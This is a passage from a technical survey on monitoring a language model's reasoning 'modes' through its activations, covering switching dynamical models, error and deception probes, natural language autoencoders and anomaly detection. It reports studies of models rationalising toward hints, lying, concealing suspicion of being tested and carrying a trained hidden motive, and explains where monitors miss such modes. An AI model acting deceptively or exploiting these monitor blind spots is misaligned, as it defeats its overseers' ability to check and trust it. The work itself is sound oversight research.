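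But the control experiments don't rule out that the persistence may come from the text instead of the computation. Each model produced its own text, and a reasoning model writes longer stretches of checking and reconsidering than a base model does. Running the base model over the reasoning model's text would help separate the two explanations. Also, when the researchers themselves fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 reasoning traces, the probability of staying in a mode fell instead of rising.

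The modes correspond to recognisable kinds of work. Harrasse and colleagues used another language model to label each sentence's function. In the Qwen-1.5B reasoning model, one mode contained 78% of the sentences about uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. This makes the modes easier to interpret, but reading the text could provide much the same information.

### Good predictions without real modes

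A switching model can fit well even if the system has no modes. Linderman and colleagues fitted one to the Lorenz attractor, a system of three smooth equations whose path loops around one centre, then around another. The fitted model had two modes, each with a linear rule for one loop. These modes summarize the path usefully, but the same three equations govern both loops.

Gradual changes cause a different problem. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) for learning the latent components* (2022) describes a simulated system that moved smoothly between two kinds of rotation. A two-mode switching model recovered neither rotation and instead learned two similar modes that each mixed both. A switching model fitted to a language model that blends strategies, as several in earlier sections did, could learn similarly mixed modes. *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching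 Linear Dynamical Systems* (2024) notes that a switching model may also flip rapidly between modes when the system is near a boundary between them. On a monitor, this would look like repeated changes of reasoning.

Harrasse and colleagues tested whether order matters by shuffling the sentences of each trace before fitting. In the original order, several modes predicted the next measurement better than one linear rule, with gains in *R*² of 0.04 to 0.12 on two of the mathematics datasets. After shuffling, they predicted it worse, so the modes are not only clusters of similar sentences. But shuffling would also ruin predictions of the Lorenz attractor, so the test detects orderly change over time, whether or not it involves switching. In all six comparisons, the gains in the original order were smaller for the reasoning model than for its base model, which is surprising if reasoning training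 makes the modes more distinct.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding such a pattern does not establish that the model uses it. The paper studies models that reason in their activations without writing out the steps. One of these, Coconut, had earlier appeared to explore several paths through a graph at once. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model that lacked the feedback loop supposedly responsible for it. Removing Coconut's hidden steps left its accuracy on the graph task at 98%, although removing them in arithmetic cut accuracy from 36% to 8%.

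### When the data determine the modes

Even if real modes exist, the data may not determine them. A model is identifiable if only one set of rules could have produced the data, apart from the arbitrary numbering of the modes. Harrasse and colleagues prove this for their model under four assumptions:

- any mode can follow any other
- the number of modes is known, and no two modes have the same rule
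- every mode has some noise in every direction, and the parameters are bounded
- a mode estimator's starting belief stops mattering quickly as measurements arrive.

The first and third are mild. The second is a real restriction because nobody knows how many modes a language model has. *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems* (2023) proves a related result for nonlinear rules, and it holds whatever process generates the sequence of modes. *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (2026) extends this to rules that depend on several earlier measurements. These results would allow more realistic models, but they also assume that some switching model generated the data. Harrasse and colleagues do not claim that a language model's activations come from one.

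They also prove that fitting too many modes can make each mode seem shorter than it is. Suppose a model stays in one mode with probability 0.8, so the mode lasts five sentences on average. A fitted model could split this mode into two copies with identical rules and choose between them at random each time it stays. The data would be exactly as probable as before, but each copy would have a staying probability of 0.4 and last about 1.7 sentences. BIC would penalise the extra copy in this ideal case. In real data, the copies could fit small irregularities and improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty, as the extra modes did in the simulations by Pohle and colleagues. A reliable estimate of how long a mode lasts therefore depends on a reliable estimate of how many modes there are.

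The number of modes also depends on how the researchers compress the activations. When Harrasse and colleagues used principal component analysis instead of CEBRA, the traces tended to break into more, shorter-lived modes. They prefer CEBRA because it balances prediction and persistence, but since persistence was a reason for choosing the method, finding persistent modes with it is not evidence that a language model has them. The difference between base and reasoning models appeared with both methods, so it is more trustworthy than any particular count.

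Both studies use fixed transition probabilities, so neither includes anything like a guard. The recurrent version by Linderman and colleagues lets the probability of each next mode depend on *x*. In one test, a simulated point moved around an oval track and changed mode at particular places. The ordinary switching model could label the modes, but it switched at the wrong places when run forwards by itself. This matters for forecasting a mode rather than describing one that has already occurred.

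### Labels that use later sentences

Both studies compute their mode probabilities with the forward-backward algorithm. The forward pass is the usual belief update, and the backward pass revises each probability using everything that came later. This smoothing suits learning the rules from finished traces, but a live monitor can only use the forward pass.

Suppose a model has two modes and stays in each with probability 0.8. It is certainly in mode A, then switches to mode B for four sentences, each three times as likely under B as under A.

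| Sentence after the switch | Probability of B, filter | Probability of B, smoother |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

A chart made with the smoother would show the switch at the first sentence, when a live monitor would still have rated A more likely. Their estimates match at the last sentence because no sentences follow it. A smoother can also remove a false alarm when later sentences contradict it, so published charts of clean, long-lasting modes probably look better than a monitor's output would.

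Using later sentences can also inflate the measured quality of a fit. Suppose a number goes up or down by 1 at each step according to a fair coin. A model with the modes "up" and "down" can fit every move perfectly if it uses the move itself to choose the mode. A filter has to predict each move beforehand, so it does no better than chance. Carson and Reisizadeh define their prediction using only measurements up to the current sentence, but write that they obtained the mode probabilities by forward-backward inference. If they ran both passes over whole traces, their *R*² partly reflects information from later sentences.

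The same problem affects the state-swap test by Harrasse and colleagues. They kept the fitted rules but randomly reassigned them to the modes, so a sentence labelled mode 1 might get mode 3's rule. Predictions became much worse for every model and dataset, but swapping "up" and "down" would ruin the predictions for the coin too. The test shows that the fitted rules differ, but it cannot show that the language model depends on them, because it changes only the fitted model. The shuffling test provides some reassurance about hindsight. If access to the answer had greatly improved the switching model's predictions, that model should have beaten a single linear rule on shuffled traces as well.

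### Steering a model with fitted modes

Harrasse and colleagues also ran a more serious test by intervening on language models directly. They used the modes fitted to a reasoning model to steer its base model. Every 20 tokens, their program estimated the base model's current mode, looked up the most probable next mode in the reasoning model, and nudged the activations towards that mode's predicted path.

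Harrasse and colleagues tried steering on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With steering, it solved between 22% and 60% of them within eight attempts, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that the modes affect how the model reasons.

The comparison makes the effect look larger than it is. The unsteered model scores zero because the researchers selected problems it had failed on every attempt. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it fails eight times in a row 43% of the time, and then has a 57% chance of solving that problem in eight fresh attempts without steering. The paper reports neither fresh unsteered attempts nor random nudges of the same size, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from steering, or whether the direction of the nudge mattered.

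The nudge also switched modes less often than its description suggests. The fitted modes usually persist, so the most probable next mode is often the one the model is already estimated to be in, and the nudge then reinforced that mode rather than moving the model to a new one.

The steering program had to run live, so it could not use the smoother. It chose the mode whose average activations were nearest to the current ones, ignoring the earlier sentences and the transition probabilities. Running the smoother's forward pass alone would have given a proper filter that used both. The program also read activations mid-sentence, although the researchers had fitted the modes to activations at sentence ends. They do not report how often these live estimates matched the labels from whole traces, which is the figure a monitor's designer would most want.

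### Dropping unpromising attempts

PrefixGuard, another method from Harrasse and colleagues, uses the modes to choose between several attempts at a problem. They used past traces to give each mode a value, which is negative if the mode occurs more in wrong attempts than in right ones. An attempt's detour score is the share of its sentences in modes with negative values, so an attempt with 9 of its 12 sentences in such modes has a score of 0.75.

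PrefixGuard starts four attempts and stops each after a quarter of the token budget. It scores them using the detour score, two measures based on the transitions between modes, and the encoder's measure of reasoning quality. It then continues the best attempt, generates some new ones, and selects a final answer with another fixed scoring rule. The first round of scoring can validly use each whole opening because PrefixGuard chooses which attempt to continue only after the model has written the openings.

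The comparison method was self-consistency, which generates several answers and picks the most common. PrefixGuard was more accurate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and its average gain across all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. PrefixGuard was 2.1 points less accurate with Qwen-14B on general knowledge questions.

| Method | Average accuracy over the 12 settings |
|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 39.9% |
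| PrefixGuard | 44.4% |
| Oracle | 66.9% |

The oracle counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so no method that only chooses among those attempts could do better. PrefixGuard closed about a sixth of the gap between self-consistency and the oracle. On average, 22.5% of problems had a correct attempt that the scoring rule failed to pick, and another 33% had no correct attempt.

The consistent improvement is encouraging, but each setting had only 18 to 50 problems, and many of the gains are within the variation between runs. The largest gain, 12.5 points, came from 21 problems on which self-consistency's accuracy had a standard deviation of 21.7 points. The paper also doesn't test PrefixGuard without the modes. A simple classifier that predicts correctness from the same activations might do as well, since the modes' values also come from correctness.

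A mode with a negative value often precedes wrong answers. The model may be guessing in that mode, but it may also be working carefully on a hard problem, in which case stopping it would be a mistake. Harrasse and colleagues limit their claims to mathematical, symbolic and multi-step reasoning that a model writes out, and make none about tool use, long-term planning or reasoning without visible steps.

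## Training probes to recognise known modes

Switching models find modes without labels, so researchers have to interpret them afterwards. To train a probe, researchers first choose the mode they want to detect, then collect traces with and without it and train a classifier on the model's activations to tell the two sets apart. The classifier is easy to train, but it is harder to find labels that really correspond to the mode and to check that the probe hasn't learned something simpler, such as trace length.

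### From labelled traces to a score

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a typical recipe to predict wrong answers. They had a language model solve 100 mathematics problems, marked each answer right or wrong, and recorded the activations at the last token of each trace. For each of several layers, they then fitted a logistic regression:

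probability of error = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* holds one weight per activation and *b* is a constant. For example, if the activations are 2 and −1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.5, and the constant is −0.3, then *w*·*h* + *b* is 0.8 and the probability of error is 0.69.

Training finds the weights that make the labels most probable, with a penalty for large weights because a layer has thousands of activations and there were only 100 traces. With so many weights, a probe can fit the training labels perfectly even if the labels are random, so only its score on new problems is much evidence that it can recognise the mode.

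Yuan and colleagues chose the layer by five-fold cross-validation. They trained on four fifths of the problems, tested on the remaining fifth, and kept the layer with the best average score across the five splits. Choosing the layer with the best score inflates that score. For one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROC was 0.92 in cross-validation but 0.72 on 200 new problems. Five of the paper's nine models scored above 0.9 in cross-validation. The paper also gives results on new problems for five models, and only one of them exceeded 0.9.

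The token position determines how a probe can be used. A probe at the last token of a trace can only be used to check the finished trace, while one at the last token of the prompt could be used to stop a bad trace before it starts.

All traces of the same problem should go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the probe can learn to recognise the problem. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained the same probe with the data split by problem and then by trace. Under the trace split, 97.6% of the test traces shared a problem with a training trace. Splitting by trace hardly changed the AUROC, which was 0.817 instead of 0.814, but it more than doubled a difference they were studying between two types of failure, from 0.037 to 0.085.

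A probe should also be compared with predictors that don't use the activations, as the probe that predicted whether code would pass its tests was compared with prompt length. Subhnil and colleagues trained a classifier on eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks. It predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.78 for a model with 4 billion weights and 0.77 for one with 8 billion. The probe reached 0.81 for both, a smaller lead than the 0.05 they had decided beforehand to require before crediting the activations.

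### Using hints to create labels

A probe for rationalising needs traces in which researchers know that the model was rationalising. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, created them by asking each multiple-choice question with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's suggestion, a tag in the prompt, or an answer that the model had supposedly already given. If the hint points to B, the two answers give the label:

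| Label | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | A | B |
| Resistant | A | A |
| Aligned | B | B |

Motivated and aligned traces are hard to tell apart by reading because both argue for B. For the expert and tag hints, the researchers also removed every trace that mentioned the hint. They tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Their probe was nonlinear and learned which directions in the activations matter most.

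Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes separated motivated cases from all others with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. At that point, they also distinguished motivated from aligned cases about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the prompt, the whole trace and the answer. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and narrowly for Llama.

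Another probe predicted which option the hint had named. In one setting with Qwen3-8B, the probe's accuracy at layer 20 was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance level of 25% in the middle, and 95% near the end. If this pattern holds for other hints, a monitor that samples only the middle of the reasoning could miss them.

The probes may be detecting that the hinted option looks wrong, rather than that the model is rationalising. In every aligned case, the hint agrees with the answer the model would have given anyway, and that answer is often correct, so a probe could separate the two groups using this cue alone. A good test would be to have another model answer each question without the hint and flag cases where its answer differs from the hinted one, but GPT-5-nano was the only text baseline. The label also records only that the hint changed the answer, which could happen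 without rationalising if the hint made the model consider the hinted option more carefully.

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained and tested each probe on one type of hint and one set of questions. They write that the results still need testing on subtler biases and on tasks without multiple-choice answers.

### Early signs of a wrong answer

Yuan and colleagues found that a probe could predict errors as early as the first reasoning step. On 89 examples from Qwen2.5-3B, its AUROC after that step was 0.787, which is 98% of the 0.800 it reached after the whole trace. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the first-step AUROC runs from 0.63 to 0.84. The paper's headline AUROC of 0.95 comes from a different test on 200 problems, so the 98% does not refer to it.

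A classifier that used only the words of the first step scored 0.590. The model's stated confidence was hardly more useful, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors and express confidence anyway. But a model may not have made an error by the end of the first step, and a probe that detected hard problems would predict failure just as early.

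To check this, they generated five traces for each of 50 problems and compared correct and wrong traces of the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, 18 problems had both, and the probe's average error score was 0.48 for wrong traces and 0.28 for correct ones. Problem difficulty therefore doesn't fully explain the scores for that model. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, only 14 problems had both, and the difference was reversed but not statistically significant. The comparison also appears to use complete traces, so it remains unclear how much of the first-step signal reflects difficulty.

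Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to correct errors, in four ways:

| Intervention | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the probe's error direction as the model writes | 53% → 56% at best | 60% → 64% at best |
| Pick the attempt with the lowest error score out of 12 | 62% (random pick: 56%) | 70% (random pick: 72%) |
| Ask the model to try again | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
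| Mix in activations from a correct trace, half and half | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |

The paper calls the signal "diagnostic, not causal". The experiments show that these edits are poor ways to fix errors, but they don't rule out a causal role, because mixing the activations of two runs can ruin a model's output whether or not the signal has one. On the same problems, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every intervention failed.

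The second row matters more for a monitor, which doesn't need a causal signal. When choosing among twelve attempts at the same problem, where difficulty is constant, the probe did little better than chance, while taking the most common answer scored 75% for both models. Much of the probe's accuracy elsewhere probably came from distinguishing hard problems from easy ones.

### When further reasoning is redundant

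Reasoning models often keep checking after solving a problem. In *ROM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to recognise when reasoning changes from productive to redundant. They labelled everything up to the end of the first correct solution as productive and everything after it as redundant. Their first experiment used the 20 tokens on each side of this boundary in 61 traces. A logistic regression on Qwen3-8B's activations classified 85.9% of the tokens correctly, with an AUROC of 0.928.

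They then checked whether something simpler could explain the result:

| Possible shortcut | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Classifier that knows only position and trace length | Chance |
| Wording | Classifier that knows only words and word pairs | 63.4% accuracy |
| Wording | Probe after removing what the wording predicts | 84.6% accuracy |
| The end of any solution | Average probe score after correct and incorrect solutions | 0.80 and 0.36 |

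The last test is the most informative because models finish right and wrong solutions with similar phrases. A probe trained specifically to separate the two kinds of ending reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.54 for a classifier that used only the words. The probe still reached 0.85 within 11 traces that contained a failed attempt followed by a successful one. Problem difficulty can't explain this result because both endings in each trace belong to the same problem.

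However, another model, QwQ, generated these traces, and Qwen3-8B only processed them. The probe may therefore detect that Qwen3-8B recognises a correct solution, rather than that it has entered a redundant mode of its own.

The live version needed more than a linear probe. Wang and colleagues used a small recurrent network that accumulates evidence from token to token. Replacing the recurrent part with a linear classifier reduced accuracy on the training tokens from 96.1% to 62.5%.

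In 273 of the 284 training traces, the first attempt was correct, so a detector could do well by treating every second attempt as redundant. It would then interrupt a model that was correcting a mistake. The researchers added traces in which a wrong attempt came before a correct one and retrained the detector. On 15 traces where a model had corrected itself, the original detector interrupted too early 10 times and the retrained one twice.

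With this fix, the detector shortened outputs by 28 to 77% across five models and five benchmarks, and accuracy matched or beat normal generation in 22 of the 25 combinations. On two models, the researchers also cut traces at a fixed fraction of their length, keeping as much reasoning as the detector had. Accuracy then fell by 5 to 15 percentage points, so the detector chose its stopping points well.

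### Three kinds of wrong answer

Wang and colleagues could define their boundary with an answer key. Subhnil and colleagues studied the harder problem of how a wrong answer went wrong. They collected 144,000 traces from each of two Qwen3 models on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. For each wrong trace, they restarted the model from many points along it, usually eight times per point. They estimated the model's chance of succeeding from each point as the share of these continuations, called rollouts, that reached the right answer.

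A point counts as recoverable if this share is above 0.1 there or at any later point they tested in the same trace. Wrong traces then fall into three groups:

- In a capability gap, the trace is unrecoverable from the start.
- In a derailment (the paper's term is PIT), it is recoverable at first, until one step makes it unrecoverable.
- In a near miss, it stays recoverable to the end, but the model still gives a wrong answer.

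Suppose a trace gives these results:

| Step | Correct rollouts out of 8 | Best share from here on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

This trace derails at step 6. All eight rollouts from step 2 also failed, but some from step 4 succeeded, so the model could still solve the problem at that point. For the 8B model, about 53% of wrong traces were capability gaps, 38% were derailments and 9% were near misses.

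The researchers' confidence probe was a small neural network that read activations from two layers at each step. They trained it only on whether the final answer was right. Its probabilities were well calibrated overall, but it missed most of the wrong traces, where a miss means that it gave the trace at least a 50% chance of being correct:

| Type of failure | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
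|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Derailment | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

A stricter cutoff would catch more of them but cause more false alarms. Only about one trace in six was wrong, so even a well-calibrated probe will rarely put the chance of success below 50%. But changing the cutoff wouldn't change how the probe ranks the groups. Given a random derailment and a random near miss from the 8B model, the probe gave the derailment a higher chance of success 76% of the time. The probe may partly measure how settled the model is on its answer, since a near miss could still end up right or wrong, but the paper doesn't test this.

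After adjusting for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the initial chance of success, Subhnil and colleagues found that the probe still missed derailments more often than near misses, by 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model and 3.7 for the 4B model. The 4B gap is below the 8-point minimum they had set in advance for an effect.

They then trained another probe on the same activations, using the rollout results as labels for the wrong traces. It ranked derailments above near misses only 40% of the time. This reversal is unsurprising, because a near miss by definition still has successful rollouts at the last point tested. The two probes also differed in other training choices, so the labels may not be the only cause.

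The same activations support both orders, so neither order is evidence of how the model organises its failures. This is a problem for using a probe to identify modes. A probe called an "error detector" may also respond very differently to different kinds of error.

A mode estimator could still use such a probe if its designers measured how the probe responds in each mode. The confidence probe flags about 53% of the 8B model's near misses and 19% of its derailments. A near miss is about 2.9 times as likely to be flagged as a derailment, and an estimator could use that ratio in its update step. The probe's AUROC of 0.81 is not enough on its own to calculate this ratio.

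Activations did help with one distinction, between capability gaps and derailments. In the 8B model, a classifier that used them separated the two with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best method without activations. The classifier needed a complete trace already known to be wrong, so it could help decide whether to retry a problem but could not flag errors.

### Finding the step that went wrong

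The probes did badly at locating the step where a trace derailed. Derailments typically happen 70 to 75% of the way through a trace, so Subhnil and colleagues compared the probes with a rule that always guesses the step at the same fraction of the trace's length. A guess counted as correct if it was within two steps of the derailment.

For the 4B model, they trained a probe specifically to identify the derailing step from the complete trace. It was right for 46.3% of 2,289 derailments, compared with 46.9% for the length rule, and scored lower than the rule in all ten training runs. For the 8B model, they tested only a probe that predicts rollout results, which scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the length rule.

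The activations may still contain the information. Averaging five pointing probes beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training set-ups. The labels are also noisy because they rest on few rollouts. With 8 rollouts per point, they matched a more thorough reference about 64% of the time, and with 16, about 75%. In about half the traces, a processing error also stored activations from an earlier step as those of the final step. The researchers suspect that the noisy labels did more damage than this error.

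Live monitoring is also difficult because whether a trace has derailed depends partly on what the model writes next. Rollouts can locate the step where a trace derails without a probe. A search using about seven restart points per trace came within two steps of the correct one for 80% of derailments. This figure overstates the search's accuracy because the search used the same rollouts that had defined the labels. Generating several continuations from each restart point also takes far more compute than running a probe.

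### Lies outside the training examples

Deception is the mode people most want a probe to recognise, and labelled examples of it are especially hard to get. Researchers can tell a model to lie, but a probe trained on those lies may not recognise lies the model tells without being instructed to.

In *Rift* (2026), a logistic regression trained on the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B to separate lies from honest answers about capital cities then separated them perfectly for science and history. The result also held when the training and test topics were swapped. However, each topic had only 12 facts, and the lies all followed a similar template. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template, and suggests training on one format of deception and testing on another, which would be a stricter test. It would also help to include true answers written in the same template as the lies,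 much as Wang and colleagues compared correct and incorrect solutions that end with the same phrases.

Researchers are still working on this problem. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) studies deception unlike the training examples, and *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) examines directions in the activations linked to knowledge and persona. Rollouts might provide better labels. Subhnil and colleagues point to work by Merrill and Srivastava, who resampled models' reasoning in deception scenarios to find where the models commit to deceiving.

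### Turning activations into text

A probe can only recognise modes that are labelled in its training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that needs no mode labels. It uses two extra copies of the language model. One, the verbaliser, takes the activations for a single token and writes a short description of them. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recreate the activations from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original.

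The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

Always guessing the average activations scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Both copies are first trained on another Claude model's summaries of the preceding text, which brings the score to 0.3 or 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

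The reward doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The researchers looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

One case is close to the aim of mode estimation. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. Circuit tracing supported this explanation.

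Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also used the method to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The study sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if the description of any sampled token mentioned a test. This flagged 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark and 16% of responses in a test of destructive behaviour, but under 1% of ordinary conversations. In the destructive-behaviour test, the model never stated the suspicion in its text.

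Nobody can check these figures against what the model represents about its situation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the figures moved in the expected direction. Flags were more common in tests than in real use. Steering the activations towards "this is a test" raised the flag rate, and steering away lowered it. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

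These checks support comparisons between tests, but they don't make 26% the probability that the model suspects a test. The rate depends on how many tokens are sampled. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, sampling 50 per response would wrongly flag about 5% of responses. The method also misses cases. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, it flagged fewer responses than Claude's own writing did, counting only those where Claude openly wrote that it suspected a test. Even descriptions of tokens right next to those statements did not mention the suspicion.

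The descriptions often contain false details. One wrongly described the text as including the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Broad themes are more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. These findings concern claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about the model's reasoning may be wrong just as often, and the verbaliser might add plausible inferences that the activations don't contain.

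In a separate experiment, automated auditors investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Anthropic reports that, without access to the model's training data, auditors using the descriptions found the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors using other tools.

The descriptions also varied by layer. Those from just before the middle of the network mentioned the motive, while those from two thirds of the way through mentioned only some of the odd behaviours it caused. A description that doesn't mention a hidden motive is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. Describing more layers and tokens would help, but each description takes about 500 tokens to write, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

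## Noticing a mode nobody has described

Neither a probe nor a mode estimator can identify a mode that nobody has listed. Because the estimator's probabilities for the listed modes must add up to 1, it can assign a very high probability to one that predicts the readings badly.

In the heated room, the filters predicted 19.85 °C with the heater off and 20.25 °C with it on, and the residuals had a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees. Suppose the heater is on but someone has opened a window, and the thermometer reads 19.05 °C. That is 4 standard deviations below the "off" prediction and 6 below the "on" prediction. Both predictions are far off, but the reading is exp(18 − 8), or about 22,000, times as likely with the heater off. Starting from even odds, the estimator gives "off" a probability of 99.995%, although the heater is on. With the heater off and the window shut, a reading this far from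 the prediction would occur only about once in 16,000 readings.

### Rejecting every mode on the list

One remedy is to check whether each mode fits at all before comparing it with the others. Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, average *r*²/*S* over recent readings and reject a mode if the average falls outside the range expected from chance alone. For a single reading at the 5% level, the test rejects a mode if *r*²/*S* is above 5.02 or below 0.001. The room's values are 16 for "off" and 36 for "on", so the test rejects both modes.

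If every mode fails, the program resets them to equal probabilities and continues, in case the failures were due to chance. If no mode has passed 95% by the end of the run, it reports that the fault is not on the list.

Kong and colleagues simulated leaks in a pair of water tanks, with an unlisted fault in 20% of trials. Without the test and the reset, the error rate settled at the same 20%. With both, it fell to zero as the program used more readings at a time. This result assumes that an unlisted fault eventually produces readings inconsistent with every listed mode. At the 5% level, the test sometimes rejects the correct mode, but making it more lenient causes it to accept more wrong modes.

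### A mode without equations

Engineers can also add an "unknown" mode that makes only weak predictions. In the room, it could treat every reading from 0 to 40 °C as equally likely, which gives each one a likelihood of 0.025 per degree. If the unknown mode starts with a probability of 0.01, the reading of 19.05 °C has this effect:

| Mode | Probability before | Likelihood of the reading | Probability after |
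|---|---|---|---|
| Heater off | 0.495 | 0.00067 | 0.57 |
| Heater on | 0.495 | 0.00000003 | 0.00 |
| Unknown | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.43 |

A second reading that fitted equally badly would raise the unknown mode to about 97%.

The drawback is that the estimator becomes less sensitive to small faults. With these numbers, a fault must shift the readings by about 2.8 standard deviations, or 0.56 degrees, before the evidence for "unknown" grows on average. If a fault shifted every reading by one standard deviation, the estimator would probably never flag it, however long it lasted. If the same fault had its own equations on the list, each reading would typically multiply the odds of that fault by about 1.6, so 14 readings would typically be enough to overcome odds of 1,000 to 1 against it.

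In *Hybrid Diagnosis with Unknown Behavioral Modes*, Hofbaur and Williams (2002) give the unknown mode no equations. A single Kalman filter for the whole machine can't run with equations missing, so their program splits the machine at the quantities that sensors measure and runs a separate filter for each part. If a valve is in the unknown mode but a sensor measures its flow, the program can keep tracking the rest of the machine by feeding that measurement to the next component and allowing for the noise the sensor adds.

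The likelihood of all the readings is the product of the likelihoods for the separate parts. Hofbaur and Williams drop the square root from the formula, so each factor is at most 1, and they use 1 for any part they can't predict. The unknown mode then has a likelihood of 1 for every reading, so only the transition probabilities count against it.

They tested this on a simulation of the plant growth chamber. At minute 700, a flow regulator began to drift open, a fault that is hard to list because the drift could go in either direction at any speed. The program classified the regulator's mode as unknown at minute 727. From minute 769 it classified the regulator as "stuck open", a listed mode that the drifting regulator increasingly resembled. A listed fault in the lights began at minute 900, and the program identified it by minute 904. The lights failed suddenly and the regulator drifted slowly,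 so the two delays don't show how much the missing equations slowed detection.

### Unusual processing

Nobody has equations for a language model's ordinary modes either, but researchers can collect trusted examples, on which they believe the model works as intended, and learn what its internals look like on them. They then flag any output the model produces in an unusual way. This approach is called mechanistic anomaly detection.

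The term "mechanistic anomaly detection" comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Paul Christiano wrote in 2022, describes a hypothetical model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal what it knows.) In every trusted example, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. Then a robber replaces it with a fake between two frames of video. The model still predicts that the cameras will show a diamond, but for a different reason.

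Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs. ARC wants to detect strange handling of an input, even if the input and output both look normal. For example, if a model had calculated every sum in the trusted data, recalling the answer to 36 + 59 from memory would be an anomaly, even though 95 is correct. A good detector would not flag a very odd prompt if the model handled it in its usual way.

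ARC hopes to define a model's reasons formally. Experiments so far have used simpler substitutes, usually a statistical summary of the activations.

### Distance from the trusted examples

The standard summary is the Mahalanobis distance:

*D* = √((*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*))

Here *h* is the list of activations for the new input, and *μ* is the average list for the trusted examples. Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. With a single activation, *D* is the number of standard deviations from the average. The *r*²/*S* in the test by Kong and colleagues is this distance squared, but measured from a prediction instead of an average.

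Suppose a layer has two activations, *a* and *b*. On trusted inputs, each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they are usually high together or low together. The formula becomes *D*² = (*a*² − 1.8*ab* + *b*²)/0.19.

| Activations | Ordinary distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 4.47 |

The second input is closer to the average, and neither of its activations is unusual alone. It gets the larger Mahalanobis distance because the two activations rarely have opposite signs.

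For a real layer with 4,096 activations, the covariance matrix Σ contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, and researchers may have only a few hundred trusted examples to estimate them from. They therefore have to simplify Σ, for example by measuring distance only along the directions in which the trusted activations vary most.

### Quirky models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested many anomaly detectors on models with two known modes. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob. The tasks covered arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of texts.

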